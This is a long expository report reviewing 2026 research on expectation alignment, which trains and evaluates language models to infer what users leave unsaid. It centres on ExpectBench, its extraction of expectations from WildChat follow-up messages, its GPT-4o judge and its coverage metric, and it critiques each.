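# Training language models to infer what users expect before answering

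## What users expect from an answer and leave unsaid

In recent research on language models, expectation alignment means making a model's response meet what its user wants, including what the request leaves out. Users seldom specify a task in full. They ask for an essay or a travel plan in a line or two, read the reply, and only then complain that it is too long or too stiff. Several research groups now use such complaints, real or simulated, to train models to infer users' wishes earlier.

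In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (ICML 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues collected corrections from real conversations and used them to build a benchmark, ExpectBench. They also proposed LENS, a method that supplies a model with inferred expectations. They argue that assistants disappoint users mainly because the models fail to work out what users value, and that the remedy is to model expectations explicitly. Other groups have trained models to ask questions, or to learn from corrections without any separate model of the user.

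### A cover letter and seven corrections

In one conversation, for which Li and colleagues print all the user's messages, the user starts by asking for a cover letter and pasting in a résumé and a job posting. The résumé belongs to a video editor and writer who studied film in Colorado, spent nine years in China and once taught English to children. The employer, Annie Wright Schools, wants a middle-school teacher of digital media and design, whose projects will follow the design cycle of the International Baccalaureate (IB), an international school curriculum.

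The user sends seven follow-up messages after the first draft. He first asks for three paragraphs, without his email address or phone number. He then calls the letter "a bit grandiose" and asks for more personality and fun. He finds the new version too excited and asks for another try, perhaps with a witty joke. He likes the result and asks the model to add that he has just returned to America from China and is eager to begin life in his home country. In the fifth message, he objects to the cold opening and asks for the China passage to fit better with the rest of the letter. In the sixth, he asks for concrete examples from the résumé and no mention of the IB, and repeats his request for three paragraphs and some personality. In the last, he abandons the latest draft for another version and asks the model only to remove the IB and cut the letter to three paragraphs.

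Li and colleagues used a language model to condense these messages into five expectations. The letter should be concise but keep the key qualifications, be personable with subtle humour, cite specifics from the résumé, mention the return from China and the eagerness to start life at home, and work that story in smoothly. The list omits the contact details and the IB, although the user raised the IB twice.

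Li and colleagues say the follow-ups reveal what the user had in mind from the beginning. Comparing the wishes with the original request shows that this is plausible for some and doubtful for others.

| Wish | What the request offers | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| A concise letter | Cover letters are short by convention | A careful reader could guess it |
| Concrete examples from the résumé | The user asks for a letter "using" the résumé | A careful reader could guess it |
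| Exactly three paragraphs | Nothing | Only the user could supply it |
| No email address or phone number | Both stand at the top of the résumé | Only the user could supply it |
| Return from China, eagerness to be home | Nine years in China and a wish to work for a US company; nothing about homecoming | The move is guessable, the feeling is not |
| No mention of the IB | The posting gives the IB a prominent place | Only the user could supply it, perhaps after seeing a draft |
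| Less grandiose, then less excited | A school job suggests some warmth | Formed, or at least sharpened, on seeing drafts |
| A warmer opening, a better-fitted China passage | Nothing, since both complaints concern particular drafts | Formed on seeing drafts |

The sorting involves judgement, and the wishes about tone could belong in a different group. A good writer might have avoided grandiosity unprompted, but nobody could have told from the request how much fun was too much. The IB is the hardest case for any method that infers expectations. Applicants normally echo the language of a posting, so a careful reader would have included the IB, but this applicant did not want it.

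When only the user has the missing information, the obvious solution is to ask. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) judge a question by how much its answer improves the final result. Their example is a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of, and the table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. The assistant therefore has to guess something about the picture's purpose before it can choose a good question.

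Asking users what they want fails when they don't know yet. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who requests a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" but can't say which tone. An intimate draft feels like too much, and a cooler one feels too distant. After several turns, the user realises that the essay should be emotionally restrained but still personally revealing. The paper calls this intent discovery and distinguishes it from intent elicitation, where the user already knows what they want but hasn't said it. Similarly, a participant in the study of the email-writing tool *PersonaMail* (2026) explained that before modifying a text "I usually need to first think about what my intent really is". Others found it easier to pick from several versions than to work out what bothered them about one.

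Kim and colleagues write the user's known requirements at turn *t* as a set I_t and assume that the set only grows (I_0 ⊆ I_1 ⊆ … ⊆ I_T). They acknowledge that this leaves out people who abandon or reverse a wish. The applicant is at least close to reversing one when he goes back to a different version of his letter in his last message. They also concede that some users start with no direction and form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which gives the assistant more influence over those wishes. Such a user may not yet have any wishes for a model to infer at the time of the first request.

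### Expectation, intent, preference and instruction

An *expectation* is something a user wants a response to achieve, contain or convey, whether or not the request mentions it. This definition follows the wording Li and colleagues gave the model that extracted expectations from conversations. Each expectation applies to one response to one request, and a reader can check whether the response meets it.

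*Intent* is the purpose behind the request. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (Amirizaniani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the implicit "why" of a query. Two people can ask whether they should change jobs, one wanting help to compare options and the other wanting to understand why work has become exhausting. A list of pros and cons would suit the first person far better. The cover-letter user's intent was presumably to get the teaching job, which either a funny or a solemn letter could serve, so knowing the intent narrows the range of possible expectations but doesn't fully determine them. Kim and colleagues instead apply the word "intent" to specific requirements, such as a poem about a tabby cat, which this report calls expectations.

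A *preference* is a tendency to choose one option over another, and it can persist across many requests. Someone may generally prefer plain prose but expect a flourish in a wedding speech. Researchers can learn preferences by asking people or by watching what they choose, and the two methods can disagree. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted an AI to draft a text for them. But their choices depended on how much effort the text would take to compose, and urgency had minimal influence. Designs based on what participants said mattered to them did worse than designs that ignored it. Methods that rely on users to report what they want may therefore be misled.

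An *instruction* is what the user tells the model to do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, requires models to respect both the explicit wording of instructions and the intent behind them. It also sets defaults for what users leave unsaid, some of which context can override. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the default against swearing. The same instruction can serve different expectations. When a user asked the model to "Condense to three paragraphs", Li and colleagues recorded the expectation as a streamlined letter that keeps the key qualifications. A letter with three enormous paragraphs could follow the instruction without meeting that expectation.

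The evidence for unstated expectations comes largely from *follow-up messages*, which are anything a user writes after a model's reply. Some of them reveal nothing that was unstated. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO as the answer to whether water is wet, receives a full sentence, and complains that he had said YES or NO only. The user had stated the expectation in his request, and the model missed it. Other follow-ups extend the task or change the subject, and OpenAI concedes that it is sometimes difficult to tell a follow-up question from a change of subject. The applicant's request to mention his return from China could count as a correction or as new material.

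These terms all mean something different from what is good for the user. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its Claude models to have, distinguishes helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user, and ties it to care for people's deeper interests and intentions.

### Two meanings of "expectation alignment"

The phrase "expectation alignment" has an earlier and different use. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies people who direct an artificial agent by writing a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each state and that the agent tries to maximise. It focuses on what the person believes about the agent. Suppose an agent can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who wants the safe outcome but has mixed up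 the switches rewards pressing the wrong one, and the agent, maximising its reward, ends up in the unsafe state.

Mechergui and Sreedharan represent an expectation as a triple ⟨S, O, k⟩ of a set of states, a comparison sign and a number between 0 and 1, which together limit how often the agent may visit those states. "Never enter the unsafe state" becomes ⟨{unsafe}, =, 0⟩. A reward function satisfies the person if every behaviour they think it could produce meets all their expectations, as they understand the task. It is misspecified if at least one optimal behaviour breaks an expectation in the real task. When the supervisor confuses the switches, every reward function they would accept produces the wrong outcome. There is then no "true" reward function for the agent to recover, but the supervisor's expectation still applies to the real task.

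Li and colleagues use the phrase to mean a user's standards for a response, as does the text below, and they do not represent what the user believes about the model. Their work and Mechergui and Sreedharan's both treat a request as imperfect evidence of what someone wants. The two also overlap on one reason people leave expectations unsaid. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that people omit conditions they think could never be violated, such as that the robot should not jump onto the table.

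### How researchers train and score the models

A language model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, typically billions of numbers set by training. *Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains an existing model further on pairs of a request and a good response. For each pair, the training program changes the weights slightly so that the model gives the good response a higher probability. Another model can write the good responses. For one comparison, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write answers that met all the listed expectations.

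*Reinforcement learning* requires a score for each response instead of a reference answer. In the variant most common in this literature, the model writes several responses to one request, a scoring rule gives each a score, called the *reward*, and the update makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The choice of reward determines what the model learns. M R and colleagues hide some details of a complete image description and reward the assistant for the share of those details it recovers by asking questions.

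As a model processes a request, each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors, called *hidden states*, carry information about the text so far, but people cannot read them as words. Models convert words into vectors before processing them, so researchers can also insert extra vectors, called a *soft prompt*, directly into the input. Researchers either train these vectors directly or train a small module to produce them. The vectors can steer the output even though they don't correspond to any words.

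*Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) reduces the resources needed for fine-tuning. It keeps a table of weights W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two much thinner tables, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 has 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 numbers to train. Kim and colleagues fine-tune their models with LoRA, and Li and colleagues use it for the systems they compare with LENS. A *frozen model* is one whose own weights stay fixed throughout training.

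Most of these projects could not pay people to grade every response, so they use a *model judge*, a language model that scores another model's output, often against a list of criteria called a *rubric*. Li and colleagues give GPT-4o the request, the response and the user's expectations, and have it score the response on each expectation from 1 (not satisfied at all) to 5 (fully satisfied). Amirizaniani and colleagues use the same model judge both to reward responses in training and to grade the finished system, which makes it harder to tell whether its answers are better or only fitted to that judge.

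### Four routes to the unstated wish

In LENS, a small model reads the request, a trained connector translates its output into soft prompt vectors, and a frozen main model answers with those vectors in its input. An expectation encoded this way is a *latent expectation*, which the user cannot inspect. Amirizaniani and colleagues have the model write down the likely intents before it answers. A person can at least read and dispute a *written intent* of this kind. Both methods rely only on the request and what training has taught the model about other people's requests. Either could plausibly have produced a shorter letter with more of the résumé in it, but neither had access to this applicant's wish to leave out the IB.

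M R and colleagues train the assistant to ask the user questions. A question could have settled the matter of the phone number before the first draft, if the assistant had thought to ask about it. Kim and colleagues also have the assistant offer drafts and options, for users who cannot yet answer a question. Kleine Buening and colleagues train directly on users' follow-up messages, without a separate account of expectations. They compare the probability the model assigns to each token of its reply before and after it is given the user's next message, and adjust the weights towards the later probabilities. This comes too late to improve the letter that prompted the complaint, but it may help with the same user's next request or with requests from other people who want similar things.

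## How expectations are extracted from follow-up messages

Li and colleagues base their claims about how badly models meet expectations on ExpectBench, so those claims depend heavily on what they counted as an expectation. They started from logged conversations, kept those in which the user sent follow-up messages after a long answer, and had a language model rewrite these messages as a list of criteria. The model being tested sees only the user's first request, and a judge scores its response against the list.

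### From 4.8 million conversations to 12,000

The conversations come from WildChat, whose creators offered free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to anonymous logging. The dataset held 1 million conversations when *WildChat* (2024) introduced it, and Li and colleagues worked from 4.8 million. Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, warns that the service mainly attracted developers and others connected with IT, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on sites that require registration.

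Li and colleagues kept conversations of 3 to 15 turns, which they considered long enough to contain feedback and short enough to stay on topic. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) dropped conversations of more than five turns because these tend to cover several topics, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) set the limit at ten. A 15-turn limit may still be defensible, because Jin and colleagues found that after the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were new attempts at the same task with some feedback.

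Requests had to contain between 10 and 3,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. "Rejected" responses, presumably those the user went on to correct, needed at least 450 tokens, or roughly 340 English words. Response length is used as a proxy for prompt quality. Li and colleagues follow the practice of Jin and colleagues, who explain that unclear, ambiguous or conflicting prompts tend to produce short, uninformative answers. This filter is awkward for a benchmark of unstated expectations because ambiguous requests leave more unsaid than clear ones. It also excludes users who complained about getting only a few lines but keeps those who complained about getting too much.

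Li and colleagues then used a classification tool to remove conversations about coding and mathematics, where correctness is better defined. They also dropped conversations involving images or video and kept the ten most frequent languages. The finished benchmark has only nine, and they don't explain why: English, Russian, Spanish, Chinese, French, Portuguese, Arabic, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Finally, human reviewers removed noisy cases, but Li and colleagues don't report how many were removed or how often the reviewers agreed.

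They also don't mention limiting how much any one person contributes. Lin and colleagues kept only the last conversation from each device and discarded near-identical requests. Jin and colleagues removed a stock template for writing image prompts and excluded users with more than 100 conversations, because those users' messages often came from programs. Without such steps, a few prolific users could account for many of the instances.

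### The instructions for extraction

Li and colleagues extracted the expectations with a model they describe only as strong. They told it to list the explicit or implicit preferences that the follow-up messages revealed about the first request. It was not to restate that request or include new or extended requests beyond the first request's scope or subject. It was also told not to guess at wishes the user had not expressed, and to leave out mechanical or literal instructions and anything trivial. The model could answer that a conversation contained no meaningful expectation, and it wrote every expectation in English, whatever the user's language.

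The ban on literal instructions probably explains why the cover-letter applicant's list of expectations doesn't mention his contact details or the IB. But Li and colleagues say in their commentary that the extracted expectations cover the contact details. A letter with his phone number and praise for the IB could score 5 on every item in the list.

The instructions mention the first request and the follow-up messages but not the assistant's replies. If the extracting model worked without the replies, it could not check whether the first answer lacked what the user later asked for, or identify which draft a complaint was about.

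This procedure produced 12,000 instances, half for training and half for testing, with 34,876 expectations, or an average of 2.91 per instance. The requests average 366 tokens, which Li and colleagues present as a sign of realism. But first requests in the WildChat release that Jin and colleagues analysed averaged 725 characters, which would be about 180 tokens in English. Languages that need more tokens per character may explain part of the gap, but the users in ExpectBench still seem to have spelled out more than most users do before getting their first answer.

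### Ten dimensions of expectation

To compare models by type of expectation, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o derive a set of categories, which they call dimensions, from the data. The full list was too long to process at once, so they divided it at random into 15 batches, which would hold about 2,325 expectations each if they were equal. The procedure follows one rule:

Z(i) = Refine(Z(i−1), E_i)

Here E_i is the i-th batch of expectations, and Z(i) is the list of dimensions after GPT-4o has processed that batch. GPT-4o proposes a list from the first batch. With each later batch, it receives the current list and the new expectations, and can keep, merge, split, reword or remove dimensions, or add one if necessary. The dimensions must not overlap, and GPT-4o should aim for 8 to 12, or fewer if the expectations cluster well. After the fifteenth batch, people checked the result, and each expectation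 was assigned to one of ten dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | An expectation from the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Contextuality | Fitting the user's situation and task | A conversation should anticipate schedule changes in January |
| Creativity | Inventive, original content | Include a girl in a dreamy field with a butterfly on her hand |
| Coherence | Logical order and clarity | Rearrange the names in a table |
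| Conciseness | Brevity without losing the essentials | Keep each section of a presentation under ten minutes |
| Consistency | Uniform style and professional format | Use straight quotation marks and parentheses, not curved ones |
| Empathy | Response to emotional nuance | Show a character's sentimental reaction to his daughter's name |
| Versatility | Several ways of solving varied problems | Identify the staff a project team needs |
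| Practicality | Realistic, applicable knowledge | Explain how consumers benefit from a lower environmental impact |
| Engagement | Holding the user's interest | Add examples and exercises to a lesson |
| Compliance | Factual accuracy and adherence to directions | Give the information a specified search-optimisation model requires for each fable |

Practicality and Compliance account for a substantial share of the expectations, but the boundaries between dimensions are loose. Li and colleagues classify a wish for a "more structured and formal" interview script as Consistency, although structure belongs to Coherence. Compliance combines factual accuracy with following instructions, and a response can easily do one without the other. The straight quotation marks are hard to reconcile with the instruction to ignore surface-level content.

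GPT-4o never processes the whole collection at once, since earlier batches influence later rounds only through the current list. Li and colleagues call the final taxonomy stable, but they don't report whether reordering the batches produces the same ten dimensions.

### Does a follow-up show what the first answer lacked?

Li and colleagues treat follow-up messages as natural signals that the response did not provide what the user expected. This interpretation holds only if the message concerns the original request and the first answer fell short of that request.

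Many messages don't meet the first condition. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. Excluding each conversation's opening request, about 55% of the messages were new requests and 36% were renewed attempts with feedback. Estimates vary widely with the definition of feedback. *WildFeedback* (2024) found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of WildChat's multi-turn conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages.

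The disagreement is partly about how to interpret a follow-up question. One user in WildChat asked about the cultural significance of wearing a hood in a fictional world, then asked how the different social classes there viewed the practice. Jin and colleagues count the second question as feedback that reveals a perspective the user values, whereas Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, generally treat relevant follow-up questions as a sign that the user liked the answer. The wording of the second question fits either interpretation.

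Language models also make mistakes in detecting feedback. With Liu and colleagues' improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of those it flagged were correct. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction had a Cohen's kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), similar to the agreement among people. Li and colleagues gave their model a different task and may have used a better model, so these error rates don't carry over directly. But Li and colleagues measured agreement with people only for scoring responses, not for extracting expectations, and these error rates make that a serious omission.

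Some of the listed expectations look like new requests despite the exclusion rule. In the clearest case, a user making a medieval fantasy game wants six countries described on nine points, from coats of arms to internal politics. Li and colleagues list two expectations for the answer, that it specify which countries border one another and that it suggest real nations as inspiration for each. Borders are a natural part of describing countries, but suggesting real nations is additional work that the user gave no hint of wanting in the request. GPT-4o covered all nine points for every country but scored 1 and 2 out of 5 on these expectations.

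Other examples raise the same doubt, though Li and colleagues don't print the original requests. One expectation is to develop mathematical or computer models for allocating resources in subway construction. Another is a more detailed discussion of how to reduce cyberbullying, extended to 800 words. Each could just as easily have been the user's next task as a correction to an inadequate answer.

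In another case, the extracted expectations seem to belong to fictional characters rather than the user. The user asked for an invented forum conversation about a block of television cartoons. The resulting list begins with what "the user community" expects of the channel, such as a distinct identity and updated graphics between programmes. These look like opinions for the characters to voice, or perhaps a real forum's opinions, rather than criteria the user would apply to the text. Li and colleagues present the case as a success because the response scored 5 on every item.

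### The users who never complain

Satisfied users are largely absent from ExpectBench because it includes a conversation only if the user expressed an unmet or further wish. Jin and colleagues note that people often end a conversation once they are satisfied, and praise made up 1.25% of the messages they classified. Users who give up in annoyance after one bad answer are missing too. Suppose 100 people ask for a cover letter, 70 use the first draft and 30 ask for changes. ExpectBench could include only those 30, so its average scores don't estimate how satisfied users are in general.

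Within each conversation, too, the extracted expectations tend to be the ones that an earlier model missed. The applicant never asked for correct spelling or the right employer's name, presumably because the drafts already had both, so a response graded against a list built from his complaints gets no credit for either.

The lists also depend on how that earlier model failed. WildChat's users were reacting to ChatGPT, and a different assistant would have provoked different complaints. A newer model earns credit for avoiding ChatGPT's grandiose tone, but if it makes a mistake ChatGPT didn't make, the list may not cover it. Jin and colleagues say the patterns in their own WildChat statistics are tied to current models' capabilities and should change considerably. Researchers can still compare two models on the same instances, but the comparison is based on an older system's shortcomings.

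### Criteria written by models and experts

Li and colleagues work from complaints because they want users to set the standard for an answer. The usual alternative is to have a model or an expert write the criteria. For WildBench, a set of 1,024 challenging requests also from WildChat, Lin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to produce a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for each request. People then reviewed the checklists.

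One user requests an essay of more than 1,200 words on the effects of the G20 summit, written in poetic prose with plenty of data, a passage on the role of young people, and references to ancient Indian history. Lin and colleagues print six of the checklist questions, and five are these demands rephrased as questions. The sixth, whether the essay has a clear and logical structure, would suit almost any essay.

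Li and colleagues object that such checklists reflect a model's interpretation of the task rather than the user's assessment after reading an answer. The cover letter example supports this objection, since a checklist written from the request alone is unlikely to have included the applicant's eagerness to be home. Li and colleagues raise a similar objection to expert rubrics, such as those of the medical benchmark HealthBench, which record what specialists consider appropriate. They also consider simulated users too simple to reproduce the variety of real expectations.

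Experts can better identify what a good answer requires when users don't know themselves. A person asking about a headache may never complain that the reply omitted the warning signs of a stroke, but a doctor would list them as a requirement. ExpectBench also depends on model interpretation, since a model selected which of the users' words to count and rewrote them in more abstract terms.

Some independent evidence also supports model-written checklists. Lin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between top-ranking models' WildBench scores and their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between models' answers. This shows that checklists can help rank models much as voters do, but not that they capture what a particular user wanted. Li and colleagues report no comparable test of the expectations they extracted against users' own ratings.

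## How well models satisfy and predict expectations

Li and colleagues use the recorded expectations for two tests. In the first, a model answers the request and GPT-4o scores the answer against those expectations. In the second, the model tries to guess the expectations from the request alone. The six models they tried did poorly on both. The models may misjudge their users, but the low scores could also come from a strict judge or from expectations nobody could have guessed.

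### From single expectations to a score

Li and colleagues forbid the judge any "generous or assumption-based scoring". GPT-4o has to assess each expectation separately and count only what the answer explicitly contains, on this scale:

| Score | When the judge gives it |
|---|---|
| 5 | The answer clearly and specifically fulfils every required element |
| 4 | Every element is there, with minor weaknesses such as thin detail |
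| 3 | Only some of the required elements are there |
| 2 | The answer touches on related ideas but misses the core requirement |
| 1 | The answer doesn't address the expectation |

Expectations with several parts are hard to meet under these rules. The cover-letter applicant wanted his letter to mention both his return from China and his eagerness to begin life at home, and a letter that mentioned only his return could score no higher than 3. The judge also must not infer satisfaction from an answer's tone, which is odd because some of the benchmark's expectations, such as subtle humour, are about tone.

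An answer's score is the unweighted average of its scores on each expectation. In the fantasy-game example, GPT-4o scored 1 and 2, for an average of 1.5. The nine points it covered for each country don't add to its score, because the list of expectations contains only what the user asked for afterwards.

Li and colleagues also print two answers to a request for a BBC drama in which the leads of two police series meet. GPT-4o, acting as judge, scored Mistral-7B's synopsis 2, 3, 2, 2 and 2 on the five recorded expectations, a mean of 2.2, and gave its own synopsis 5 on all of them. GPT-4o's version is fuller, and it does make the older detectives "older and wiser" and their alliance uneasy. But one expectation was that the story bring in relevant social and political issues. GPT-4o's synopsis offers little beyond corruption, failing institutions and the influence of politics and the media,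 and otherwise just describes the story as having social commentary. Mistral-7B's synopsis also centres on police corruption, yet it scored 2 on this expectation. A judge told to reject vague content could reasonably have given GPT-4o's synopsis less than 5 on it.

### What the judge's agreement with people establishes

To check GPT-4o as a judge, Li and colleagues randomly sampled 100 requests with 283 expectations and had four people score the answers under the same rules. GPT-4o's agreement with them had a Cohen's kappa of 0.626, and its scores correlated with their combined scores at 0.963.

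Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, while kappa, in its usual form, counts only exact matches. A judge that always scored answers one point lower than people did would still have a perfect correlation of 1. Together, the two figures suggest that GPT-4o ranks answers much as people do but often gives a different score, usually by one step. Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time, and Li and colleagues don't explain how they combined four people into one rater or how well the four agreed with one another.

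The check is good evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubric as a careful person would, but it doesn't show that the user would have been satisfied. The annotators had nearly the same instructions as the model, including the advice to score conservatively, and none of them had written the requests. If the extracted list omits something the user cared about, as the cover-letter list omits the IB, the annotators and GPT-4o can agree perfectly on a score that the user would reject.

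Models judge satisfaction much less reliably without a list of criteria. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 models conversations from a Chinese AI assistant and asked whether the user's feedback on the answer had been positive or negative. Half the cases were negative, so guessing would score 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the models without special training, at 75.3%, but it recognised 89.1% of the satisfied users and only 61.5% of the dissatisfied ones. All 26 models recognised satisfied users more often than dissatisfied ones. ExpectBench's judge avoids this difficulty because it receives the criteria, but its scores can be no better than those criteria.

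Users' own ratings would not fully settle the matter either. Morabito (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, found that such ratings, including the preference data behind public leaderboards, reflect what users had been led to expect of the model at least as much as the model itself. Two users could therefore rate the same letter differently because they had heard different things about the system that wrote it.

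Another weakness of ExpectBench is that GPT-4o derived the ten dimensions, scores every answer, and is one of the six models under test. Language models may favour text that resembles their own, and Li and colleagues don't report results from a second judge or break down GPT-4o's agreement with people by model. This possible bias matters most for the ranking, because GPT-4o's lead over the next model is tiny.

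### Six models, none from the 2026 frontier

GPT-4o came first with an average score of 2.72 out of 5. The other five models, all open-weight (DeepSeek-R1-7B, GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B), averaged between 2.00 and 2.69. The typical answer therefore fell a little short of "partially satisfied" on the judge's scale. Each model's scores varied widely, with some answers near the top of the scale and many near the bottom.

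These are old or small models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other five have 7 to 9 billion parameters, few enough to run on a single good graphics card. Because those five are nearly the same size and GPT-4o's size is undisclosed, the results cannot show how scale affects performance, though Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle "regardless of scale".

The test conditions may also have lowered the scores. Li and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, or somewhat under 800 English words. One expectation in the benchmark is that a discussion of cyberbullying be extended to 800 words, which would barely fit, if at all. DeepSeek-R1-7B normally writes out its reasoning before answering, and Li and colleagues don't specify whether that reasoning counted towards the limit.

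Li and colleagues found that all the models did comparatively well on Coherence and Consistency and worst on Versatility, Compliance and Practicality. They attribute this to a difference between surface presentation and deeper understanding of the task. For two of the models, they print the scores in full:

| Dimension | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 2.47 | 2.77 |
| Empathy | 2.43 | 2.66 |
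| Engagement | 2.30 | 2.44 |
| Consistency | 2.22 | 2.52 |
| Contextuality | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Conciseness | 2.14 | 2.42 |
| Practicality | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| Creativity | 2.08 | 2.33 |
| Compliance | 2.03 | 2.24 |
| Versatility | 1.95 | 2.09 |

The explanation only partly fits these numbers. Empathy is hardly a matter of surface presentation, yet both models scored higher on it than on Consistency. The differences are also small, since each model's best and worst dimensions are less than 0.7 points apart, while even the best is more than two points below the maximum score.

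It is also hard to tell how low 2.72 is. The lists consist of things an earlier assistant had mostly failed to provide, and Li and colleagues give no score for a human writer. They had GPT-4o write answers after seeing the expectations, as training material for another experiment, but they don't report how those answers scored. If those answers averaged 4.8, lack of information would explain most of the shortfall. An average of 3.5 would suggest that the cause is the judge's scoring or expectations that are difficult to meet.

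There appears to be no published ExpectBench run on a 2026 frontier model. The nearest comparison is another test by Hong and colleagues, in which newer models answered 4,900 requests whose original answers had drawn explicit negative feedback. A reward model trained on user feedback predicted that users would be pleased with 57.1% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best performer, 44.5% of those from Claude Opus 4.7 and 41.2% of those from GPT-5.5. These shares are rough, because the reward model predicted real feedback correctly only 77.2% of the time. They suggest that newer models still often fail on requests that have already gone wrong once, but they can't be used to infer ExpectBench scores.

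### Guessing the list in advance

For the second test, Li and colleagues ask a model to read only the first request and predict ten expectations, most important first. *Coverage* is the share of the user's recorded expectations that the predictions match. For a request *q* with recorded expectations E(q), coverage by the first *k* predictions is

Cov_k(q) = (number of e in E(q) for which Sim(ê_i, e) ≥ 0.8 for some i ≤ k) / (number of expectations in E(q))

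Here ê_i is the *i*-th prediction and Sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues average the result over all requests, for *k* = 3, 5, 8 and 10.

Suppose a list contained only three of the applicant's expectations, and a model's closest predictions had the ranks and similarities below. The predictions and numbers are invented.

| Recorded expectation | Closest prediction | Rank | Similarity | Covered at k = 3 | Covered at k = 10 |
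|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise, with key qualifications kept | Keep the letter brief and focused | 2 | 0.91 | Yes | Yes |
| Specific references to the résumé | Support claims with past work | 5 | 0.84 | No | Yes |
| Return from China and eagerness to be home | Explain the move to a US employer | 7 | 0.46 | No | No |

Coverage is 1/3 at three predictions and 2/3 at ten. Coverage doesn't penalise wrong predictions, so the other seven could all be wrong without lowering the score. If the second similarity were 0.79 instead of 0.84, coverage at ten would fall to 1/3, although the prediction would be no less useful.

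Coverage rose with the number of predictions, but even with ten, the best model covered only about 40% of users' expectations. The average list has 2.91 expectations, so ten predictions covered a little more than one of them. The models anticipated expectations about clarity and consistency more often than those about practical knowledge, compliance or versatility. Li and colleagues note that the dimensions with low coverage are largely those with low satisfaction, and conclude that models don't satisfy the expectations they fail to anticipate.

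A model that is good at one of these abilities isn't always good at the other. In Hong and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 was second-best at recognising users' feedback, scoring 75.0%, but the reward model approved only 30.8% of GPT-5.2's own answers, the second-lowest share. This shows that a model can know a lot about what users dislike and still not use that knowledge when writing. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because recognising a displeasing answer is easier than predicting expectations from a request.

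The highest achievable coverage is unknown, because Li and colleagues did not ask people to make the same predictions. Perfect coverage is surely impossible, since some of the applicant's wishes were known only to him and others probably formed as he read the drafts. A score of 45% from attentive people would mean the best model is already close to the practical limit, while a score of 80% would mean it misses much of what can be inferred from the request.

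The matching adds further uncertainty. Li and colleagues compute similarity with BART-MNLI, a model trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This relation can hold in only one direction, as "the letter should be short, warm and funny" implies that it should be warm, but not the reverse. Li and colleagues don't explain how they turned the model's output into a similarity score. The matcher may miss paraphrases such as "support claims with past work" and "include specific references to the résumé", which ask for much the same thing although neither strictly follows from the other. It may also accept predictions too broad to be of much use to a writer. Li and colleagues checked their judge against people but report no such check for the matcher, so 40% could be too low or too high.

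### What users report thinking

ExpectBench reconstructs expectations from what users wrote next. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people to record their thoughts while they chatted. The 1,058 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, had ten minutes for each of two everyday tasks they chose. Each participant used one of 20 models without knowing which. They could annotate their own messages with their reasons for sending them and the model's replies with their reactions, and the models could not see these notes. The study collected 2,155 conversations with 10,174 annotations.

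GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted the notes into categories and classed 72.2% of the reactions as clear approval, so conversations selected for complaints are not typical. About 24% expressed dissatisfaction with an answer's content, presentation or scope, yet only 2.9% of user messages were renewed attempts at the same task. Even after a reply they disliked, participants usually went on to extend the task. The 2025 analysis of WildChat classed 36% of follow-ups as renewed attempts, so the share depends heavily on the setting or the definition. Still, any method that learns only from follow-ups will miss dissatisfaction that users don't express in them.

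One participant asked for a three-day gym routine and also got advice on nutrition, cardio and next steps. He complained in a private note that he had only wanted the routine, but his next message asked for a five-day diet, which could suggest that he liked the nutrition advice. In another conversation, a participant's note on a meal suggestion began with "Wow" and praised its detail. He replied that he had no microwave and asked for other ideas, which an extraction model could easily treat as a sign that the answer was inadequate.

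Jin and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 could infer the notes. They gave each model the conversation up to and including a user's message and had it guess the reason for that message. For guesses about the user's reaction to a reply, they gave it the conversation through that reply and the user's next message, if there was one. Another model then rated how closely each guess matched the real note, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (the same meaning).

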